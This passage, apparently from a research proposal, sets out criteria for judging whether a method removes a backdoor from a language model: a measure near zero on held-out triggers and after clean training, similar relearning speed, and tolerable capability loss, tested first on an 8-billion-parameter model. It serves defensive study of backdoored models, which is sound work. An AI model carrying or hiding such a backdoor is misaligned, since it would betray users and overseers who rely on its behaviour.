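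A method passes for a particular backdoor if it meets three conditions. $D$ must stay close to zero, both on held-out triggers and after further clean training. The treated models must relearn the backdoor at about the same speed. The losses in step 4 must be small enough that someone would still want to use the model. Researchers could run the whole test on an 8-billion-parameter model first and repeat it at larger sizes only for the methods that pass.
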